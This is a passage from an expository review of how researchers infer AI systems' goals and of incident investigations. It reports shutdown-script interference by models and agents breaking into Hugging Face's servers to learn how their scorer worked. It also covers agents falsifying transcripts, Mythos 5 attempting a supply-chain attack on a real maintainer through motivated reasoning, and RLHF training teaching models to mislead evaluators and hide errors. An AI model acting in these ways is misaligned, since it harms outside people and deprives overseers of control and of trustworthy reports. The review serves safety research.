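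In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions could explain this, since they usually lead to longer reasoning, so the experimenters also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally successful. A larger reasoning allowance reduced incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced it much more, but this is seldom possible for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

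The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks did better overall, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. This suggests that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

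Incoherence can rise even when models become less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 12 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its incoherence is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the small model, because bias has fallen faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently, but this goes further than their measurements. Bias can have causes other than a wrong goal. For instance, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry. An agent that has a goal could also show variance if it knows many ways to reach that goal. A burglar who picks a different house every night looks inconsistent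 if one records only the addresses, even though he steals every time.

The tasks also gave the models little reason to pursue anything except the right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective for these tasks was close to what the developers intended. If the objective were faulty, they would expect the bias it causes to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often a system trained on the wrong objective would pursue it consistently.

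Even so, the study gives an observer good reason not to infer a goal from a single failure. Inverse planning always ranks the goals on her list, and one will usually fit a strange action better than the rest. If she can run the same situation thirty times and the system acts differently in most runs, she should doubt that it was pursuing that goal in the first. She should also check whether the different actions lead to the same result, as they would with the burglar.

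### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such test can reveal an objective property of a system. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system that somebody chose to describe with it. They also add complications to the mouse example.

In the first case, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of zero, which seems right for the wandering mouse and wrong for the searching one. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score here, so every mouse counts as equally goal-directed. This is only a minor problem if one treats the score as a measure of evidence. An observer learns nothing about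 a mouse's interest in cheese when there is none, but she can find out more by putting some back.

They also replace the mouse with a stone in one variant, and the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs in another. The maximum-entropy score is zero in both cases, because no choice affects the result. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives an undefined value, because the best possible score equals the random score and the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined value is reasonable here, since trying and not trying lead to the same result.

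Their objection about how precisely to state a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow or an end to its hunger. The same problem arises with a language model that blocks an administrator's access to its server, an example they mention. The model might be protecting itself, protecting an unfinished task or following a security rule too strictly. One can always add another detail to a goal's description, and past behaviour will fit both versions.

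An evaluator can settle any particular question of this kind by changing the situation. For example, she can offer the mouse a yellow sponge, or let the language model finish its task and see whether it still blocks the administrator. She can't settle them all, because the possible details are endless and she will test only those that occur to her. Most of these details make no difference to how she should treat the system, but whether a model is protecting its task or itself may matter a great deal. The measures can only help her compare goals she has already listed.

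Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the second mouse behaves in a known way, an evaluator can avoid this calculation by treating that behaviour as a fixed part of the first mouse's surroundings. If the mice adapt to each other, the score depends on what the evaluator assumes about their reasoning, and none of the measures described here removes that dependence. This is a practical problem for language models, which increasingly work alongside people and other AI agents.

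Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, which they attribute to the fact that very different weights can implement the same goal. They also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is in effect looking for cheese, as long as cheese is the only yellow thing around.

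The experiment is strong evidence against one simple kind of probe, but it doesn't rule out others. Arghal and colleagues probed the activations of a single model while it worked, instead of comparing the weights of many separate networks. They recovered the approximate position that the model's activations encoded for the square the prompt told it to reach. This falls short of identifying the model's goals. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody put in the prompt would not know what to train the probe on.

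The two sides disagree less than the title of the critique suggests. Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. An observer can still discover that a measure is wrong even though it depends on her assumptions. If she decides that a model is blocking the administrator to protect its task, and it keeps doing so after the task is done, her description is wrong whether or not goals are objective properties.

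Rajcic and Søgaard propose placing AI agents in realistic simulations and watching how patterns such as persistence develop over time, instead of scoring goals. Researchers would have less need to name a goal in advance, and they could include other agents from the start. But Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the results matter only if the simulation resembles the conditions in which people will use the system, and that those conditions keep changing.

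## Investigations of why AI agents misbehaved

Evaluators usually test goal-directedness by measuring how well a model pursues a goal they chose. After an incident, investigators instead have to infer an AI agent's goal from a record of what it did, which sometimes runs to millions of words. They can question the model, read the reasoning it wrote at the time, or put it back in the same situation with one detail changed. These methods sometimes give different answers, and investigators have had to revise several of their first explanations.

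### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. They gave language models a series of simple maths problems and a computer to operate by typing commands. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut the computer down. In the instructions, the researchers had asked the model to allow this. OpenAI's o3 still interfered with the script in 7 of 100 runs, for example by replacing its contents with something harmless. When the researchers left out the request to allow the shutdown, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs.

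Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. A model that wanted to stay switched on would disable the script, but so would one that cared only about the maths, since it couldn't solve the remaining problems on a computer that was off. Palisade itself had suggested that the behaviour came from training on maths and programming, which may reward models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

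Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's experiment and found that the model treated the maths as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. They then rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

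| What the instructions said about the shutdown | How often o3 interfered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 of 100 runs |
| Please allow it | 7 of 100 runs |
| Allowing it takes priority over the problems | Never, in the DeepMind test |

This pattern fits a model that is trying to follow its instructions and has to guess which takes priority. It is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, because the new wording didn't make the shutdown any less final. A weak drive is still possible, since instructions could override it without removing it. The new instructions were both clearer and more forceful, so the test doesn't show which change made the difference.

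Palisade replied with more experiments later in 2025. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al.) reported that several newer models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. The highest rate was 97% of runs. Clearer and more emphatic instructions changed the rate, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect, but Palisade concluded that ambiguity could not fully explain the behaviour.

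Two of Palisade's other results are harder to interpret. Models resisted more when the prompt included a statement that they would never run again after the shutdown. A model that wanted to survive would be expected to do this, but the statement might also remind a model of the many stories in which a machine fights for its life. Models were also less likely to obey the request to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message, a difference that neither self-preservation nor ambiguity obviously predicts.

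The DeepMind test therefore explains the original result for the models it covered better than it explains shutdown resistance in general. If a model disables its off switch to finish some maths, its overseer still needs to know whether it will put shutdown or its task first when nobody has told it which matters more.

### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, argued that much of the research on AI scheming was repeating a mistake from 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. A model schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

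In the best-known anecdote from that period, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some signs, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have seen some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began his own project hoping to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences. He changed his mind when he studied the films of Nim's lessons and found that many of Nim's signs had followed prompts from his teachers.

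Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They think researchers too readily attribute human traits to models, rely too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lack a strong theory of what they are testing for. Like the story of the swan, a transcript of a model disabling a script is a single anecdote. To interpret it, researchers need to know how often the model does this and what it does when the supposed motive is absent. Summerfield and colleagues want experiments that could show a claim about scheming to be false, and do not argue that researchers should stop studying it.

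Researchers who study scheming reasonably answer the complaint that their evidence is anecdotal by pointing out that one successful act of sabotage shows a model can commit sabotage, whereas one apparent sentence from a chimpanzee is poor evidence of language, which is a general ability. For safety, the sabotage may be worth knowing about even if it is rare. However, this answer defends only the claim that the behaviour occurred. A claim about the model's goal is also a claim about what it would do in other situations, and one transcript is weak evidence for that.

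Investigators can also run the same AI agent through the same scene hundreds of times and change one sentence, which Terrace could not do with his subject. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test is a small example. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) measured covert rule-breaking across more than 180 test environments. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after training meant to reduce it. This meets the demand for rates, but it doesn't show whether the training changed the model's goals or made it better at recognising a test. Schoen and colleagues took the latter possibility seriously.

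### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

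The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness, which would have made the task impossible for many agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

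Finding answer keys is less plausible as the agents' main motive than it first appears, because they already knew how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. They had worked this out within hours of setting up the message board, more than two days before the main attack, and one of them had checked the method against a real flag and found that it worked. Answer keys had seemed a likely goal because Hugging Face hosted private datasets that might contain earlier attempts at similar tests.

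The agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read the transcript of each run. They expected the scorer to fail any agent that had obtained its flag other than through the specified weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" once the generated flag had appeared in its transcript. They had no way to make a flag they already possessed look legitimate, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face might hold records containing that information. Wijk and colleagues therefore judged that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

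A finding about what the agents could do thus changed the inference about what they wanted. Suppose an observer considers two motives equally likely: stealing answers and studying the scorer. If she believes the agents cannot produce the answers themselves, she might expect 60% of them to join the attack under either motive, so seeing one join doesn't change her estimate. Once she learns that they can, she might expect only 3% to join if they wanted to steal answers, but still 60% if they wanted to study the scorer. Seeing one join now lowers her probability for theft from 50% to about 5%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an observer who underestimated the agents would have kept believing the first explanation.

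Wijk and colleagues' understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents feared, so an agent could have passed by simply submitting its generated flag. If so, the attack took a great deal of unnecessary work and brought the agents no closer to a passing score. An observer who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not what the agents believed, might also have inferred the wrong goal, such as gaining control of other people's computers. The efficient-action assumption gives a sensible result only if she applies it to the situation as the agents understood it.

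The agents' stated reasons support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
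| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scoring. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. The first agent to run its own code on a Hugging Face server later coordinated others. It hoped to find earlier agents' logs but recognised that those agents might all have failed. It also reasoned that it had a large budget left and could help the others.

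One agent's change of mind about attacking Hugging Face is better evidence of its goals than the reasons it gave. It had coordinated much of the work on cheating, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, so that the agents could swap in easier ones. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that valued access to Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to stop. Overall activity on the board also fell, but that is weaker evidence, because a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, probably for some outside reason.

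### Helpers, cheats and a record the agents had altered

Wanting only to pass their own tests does not explain everything the agents did. Agents shared discoveries that no longer helped them. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. One considered its large remaining budget, gave way to pressure from other agents and wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

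That sentence also weakens the case for altruism. An agent that thinks it is poisoned has little to lose by giving up its run, so the observer should count doing so as only weak evidence that the agent values others' success. It is still some evidence, because an agent with no interest in the others would have had no reason to run the experiment. A researcher at OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues another possible explanation, which was that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases and may have mistaken messages on the board for instructions. Checking this explanation was outside the scope of the investigation.

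The agents did not seem to think anyone had authorised the attack. One wrote that its user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did. When one agent asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Across the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

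The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about the automated scorer, although the falsification looks like an attempt to deceive the people supervising them. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans was rare and weak. Some agents wrote openly about faking evidence, and one wondered whether its thoughts were being recorded at all, so they probably weren't writing that reasoning for human readers. But an agent that wanted to deceive humans and didn't write this down would leave the same record, and Wijk and colleagues say their searches could have missed stronger examples.

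The falsified transcripts also affected the investigation itself. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that the agent had faked. The fakes that the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and about 1.2 million message board entries, which was more than anyone could have read in the time available. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search and summarise the material, and checked what they could by hand. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the agents'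 motives look better than they were. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators' interpretation changed as they saw more transcripts. On their first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This made the sample a poor guide to why some agents joined and others did not. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a broader set that included almost every agent known to have used the board. Wijk and colleagues only then discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of one of the main coordinating agents.

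About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that the investigators could not query, so they could not rerun it from the start of the attack with different beliefs about the scorer. The explanation would have been much better supported if the investigators had told a thousand copies that nobody would check how they obtained their flags, and the copies had then submitted the flags and stopped.

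### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

AISI had that opportunity after an incident in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises. The tests used seven models in total, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In ten of the attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet a total of 19 times. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do.

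In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) calls this an attempted supply-chain attack, which means an attack on software that other people will install. The attempt failed, and nobody was harmed.

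The innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the project and its maintainer were part of the exercise. Its reasoning partly supports this and partly contradicts it. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent at first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm. It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, eventually concluded that the consequences were real, and carried on. AISI's first technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, left it uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

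In October, AISI published a test of the innocent explanation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. According to The Indian Express, they gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

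The edited summary did not make Mythos 5 attack less often, which suggests that mistaking the maintainer for part of the exercise was not the only reason it attacked. When the researchers asked, the model often agreed that the attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in those situations. In its reasoning, it often called the targets simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

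According to The Indian Express, Mythos 5 never gave an incorrect justification that implied its targets were real, so all its mistakes favoured carrying on. A model that was merely confused about what was real would sometimes have mistaken a simulated person for a real one. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion would let it continue with the task.

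Anthropic published a separate analysis on the same day. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic restarted the original run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. Three other models, restarted under similar conditions, did so between 0% and 13% of the time. In another Anthropic experiment, described in Dir.bg's *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора*, Mythos 5 carried on in 98% of cases after being told it was harming people. The 83% and 98% figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that the warning made Mythos 5's behaviour worse.

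AISI found that less capable Anthropic models engaged in motivated reasoning less often than Mythos 5. This may be because more capable models are better at producing arguments for what they are about to do anyway, or because they can see a way to succeed by attacking the project and so have more reason to look for an excuse. But ability can't be the only cause. Dir.bg reports that Opus 5.5 and an internal Anthropic model more capable than Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, were less inclined to continue after learning that they were causing harm. Differences in training probably matter too. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express.

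The results are strong evidence against an honest mistake, but they don't suggest that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone. The attack was a means to the information it had been asked to retrieve, and a model that gave little weight to harm would behave the same way. The cause of this indifference is still unknown. AISI accepts that written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove the model, and that doing so would take further experiments and more information about its training. AISI also tested the model only in cybersecurity exercises, where attacking is the assigned task.

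In its response, Anthropic pointed out that the evaluation had run without the safeguards it uses for general releases, and said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look harmless. It wrote that the underlying failures might not be limited to incidents of this kind.

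### Reading a transcript and running it again

Anthropic had already changed its explanation for an earlier group of incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during exercises set up by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. Anthropic first concluded that the models had believed their targets were part of the simulation, because they had regularly written this in their reasoning. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* instead attributed the attacks to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said they were.

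Anthropic had reached the new view partly by re-running the transcripts. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic restarted the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more readily admitted that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is somewhat reassuring, because the facts did eventually affect its actions. But anyone who read only its statements would have thought it was responding to the evidence well before it was.

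Another comparison tested whether the model could recognise the real internet. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident itself, the model recognised the results as real for 1% of its actions, attributed them to the simulation for 72% and ignored the question for the other 27%. As with the flags in ExploitGym, a finding about ability ruled out a simple explanation. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, so something else must have caused its failure to do so during the incident.

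That cause may be less sinister than one would infer from the gap between 79% and 1%. The copies saw each result without the prompt, whereas the model in the incident had read in its prompt that it had no internet access. Anyone told this would have some reason to treat a realistic website as a good imitation. The comparison would be fairer if the copies had read the same prompt but had no attack under way, because any remaining gap would be easier to attribute to the task. This objection is weaker against AISI's result, since its edited summary explicitly stated that the person was real.

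Re-running also showed that one transcript had made a model look better than it was. In another of the incidents, an internal research model decided that it had reached a replica of the whole internet, attacked a target, and stopped as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the run from various points, the model went on attacking in most of the new versions, so its restraint may have been luck rather than a sign that it did not want to cause real harm. By contrast, Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but mistakenly assumed that it was a permitted target. Adding hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed, which suggests that this assumption partly explains its behaviour.

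A transcript shows only one way the agent behaved in a situation, and that behaviour may be unusual. Re-running the situation shows how often the agent behaves that way and whether a particular fact changes what it does. But the re-run is a simulation, so a model that claims its targets are simulated is now right. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of one such simulation, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about what this implied for their conduct in the real world. Mythos 5 had also written that nothing was real while it was attacking real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written this.

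The investigator also has to know which fact to change. AISI could edit the statement about the maintainer because Mythos 5 had already questioned whether he was real. At Hugging Face, the agents' behaviour depended on their belief about a check that did not exist. An investigator who knew how OpenAI scored the test would have had no reason to vary that check in an experiment before reading the agents' messages about it.

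## Overseers weaker than the system they judge

An overseer may have to judge an AI system that already plans better than she does. She often has to act on her judgment before anything has gone wrong, without the chance Anthropic had to correct its explanation a month after misreading why its models had attacked real organisations. She may decide whether a company can release the system. She may also score its work during training, in which case her mistakes shape the system she will have to judge next.

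### Clearing a harmful system or restricting a harmless one

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its computers, and an overseer has to decide whether it may work unsupervised. If the agent has a harmful aim that she doesn't recognise, she may approve it, and the hospital suffers whatever harm it then does. She could also make the opposite error and restrict a harmless agent because it did something she couldn't understand, such as moving all the patient records at night. The hospital then loses the work the agent would have done. People probably underestimate this loss because they don't notice the repairs a restricted agent would have made.

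Let h be her probability that the agent's aim is harmful, L the loss from clearing a harmful agent, and C the loss from restricting a harmless one. On average she loses h × L by clearing the agent and (1 − h) × C by restricting it, so she should clear it only if

h < C / (C + L)

If L is 50 times C, she needs h to be below 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose an overseer starts with a 10% probability that an agent has a harmful aim, then watches it in a series of tests. A harmless agent always behaves well in them, and a harmful one behaves well 20% of the time. Her probability of a harmful aim drops to 2.2% after one good result and to 0.4% after two, so she can clear the agent. These results are strong evidence only because she has assumed that harmful and harmless agents usually act differently. A harmful agent that wants to keep her trust will act as a harmless one would, so its good behaviour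 is no evidence either way. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could also deliberately fail a safety test if failing served those goals.

An agent that can recognise a test needs to behave well only during the test. The table is based on the assumption that a harmful agent either recognises every test in the series and behaves well throughout, or recognises none of them.

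| Chance that a harmful agent recognises the tests | Probability of a harmful aim after one good result | After ten good results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | About 1 in 90 million |
| 20% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If there is even a 20% chance that the agent recognises these tests, her probability never falls below 2.2%, so no number of good results in them would justify clearing the agent. She would learn more from one new kind of test that the agent might not recognise.

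Suspicious behaviour can be just as uninformative. Suppose 30% of a harmless agent's plans look suspicious to an overseer, compared with 60% of a harmful agent's. Seeing a suspicious plan raises her probability of a harmful aim from 10% to 18%. A weaker overseer, who finds 90% of plans suspicious whatever the agent's aim, stays at 10%. Like the very weak observer, she can't conclude anything from the agent's actions, and since 10% is well above her 2% limit, she has to restrict harmless and harmful agents alike.

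If an agent has caused damage, an overseer may want to know whether it expected to. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't infer from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm the system believes its decisions will do.

If the overseer's scores are used to train the agent and she marks down every plan that puzzles her, training will favour plans she finds familiar, including bad ones the agent has made look familiar.

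### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of results, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to score well with it. Training the reward model is therefore also goal inference, with the human evaluator as the agent. The usual assumption is that she chooses between two runs by the Boltzmann formula, valuing each run at its total reward by her own standards. If she sees everything that happened, enough comparisons determine these totals up to a constant, which is all the developers need to find the best policy.

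*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses training in which a human overseer sees only part of each run. She compares runs by the reward she expects each one earned, given what she saw, and standard training treats these expected rewards as the true ones. The agent therefore learns whichever policy looks best to her.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The user gains 1 point if the driver is installed and another 10 if CUDA is, but loses 5 if the agent tries to install CUDA and fails. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the user loses another point because she dislikes hidden failures.

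The evaluator sees only the log. A successful CUDA installation always appears there, but a log that shows only the driver is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after installing the driver, for a total of 1 point, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −5. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. If it is 50%, she values such a log at −2. The table gives each policy's average true value and average apparent value for two of the cases that Lang and colleagues simulated.

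| What the agent does after installing the driver | CUDA installs 50% of the time, suspicion 50%: true value | Apparent value | CUDA installs 10% of the time, suspicion 90%: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has even odds of installing, the agent should try it and log any error. It learns to hide errors instead, because the evaluator thinks a hidden failure might be a sensible decision to stop and gives it some credit. When CUDA rarely installs, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a very suspicious evaluator would mistake that for a hidden failure, so the agent learns to try CUDA anyway and log the likely error, which shows that it hid nothing.

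Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. To define them, they measure how far the evaluator misjudges each run:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and apparent value are both higher than those of the truly best policy. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and true value are both lower than those of the truly best policy. The paper's example of overjustification among people is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

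They prove that if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, training in this setting can go wrong only through deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Suppose A is the best policy and B is a worse policy that looks best to the evaluator. Then B must show at least one of these failures relative to A. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation by the evaluator. Since B looks better than A but is worse, the evaluator must overestimate B more than A, or underestimate it less.

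These definitions don't require an intention to deceive. An agent can learn to suppress error messages because doing so raised its scores, without representing the evaluator. An overseer who discovers the suppressed errors has learned what her scores rewarded, but she would need other evidence to conclude that the agent wants to mislead her.

More suspicion helps only in some cases. When CUDA installs half the time, suspicion above 83% makes honest logging look best. When it installs 10% of the time, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because the agent learns to hide errors if suspicion is low and to make pointless attempts if it is high. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the agent hid its failures would judge the policy correctly on average, even without a log, but would have little need to watch the agent.

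Developers could instead correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the training program knew, in four cases where ordinary training had found the wrong policy. The correction led to the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. It failed in the case with even odds. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was ready to hide an error, so it's impossible to infer from the evaluator's choices how differently she values the two. Where no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error about her beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors, where even the smallest error could be serious.

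People don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system, so a practical version has to work with the features they do think about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises the approach by modelling which features the evaluator has concepts for and which of them she believes are present. It aims to learn from the feedback of people who may be less capable than the system they judge. Somebody still has to know what the evaluator is missing, which is easier when a log omits an error message than when nobody involved can understand the plan.

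### Training that raised approval more than accuracy

Evaluators can also judge poorly when they have all the information but too little time or skill to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models on rewards meant to resemble human approval, then asked people to judge work from before and after training without telling them which was which.

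For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each, with the story available. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments. After training, the models were right about as often as before, but the evaluators approved their work more often.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they approved, before and after |
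|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy automatic tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the worst case, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so reduced effort does not explain the result. Wen and colleagues report that the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and that its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but usually failed the evaluator's first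 test.

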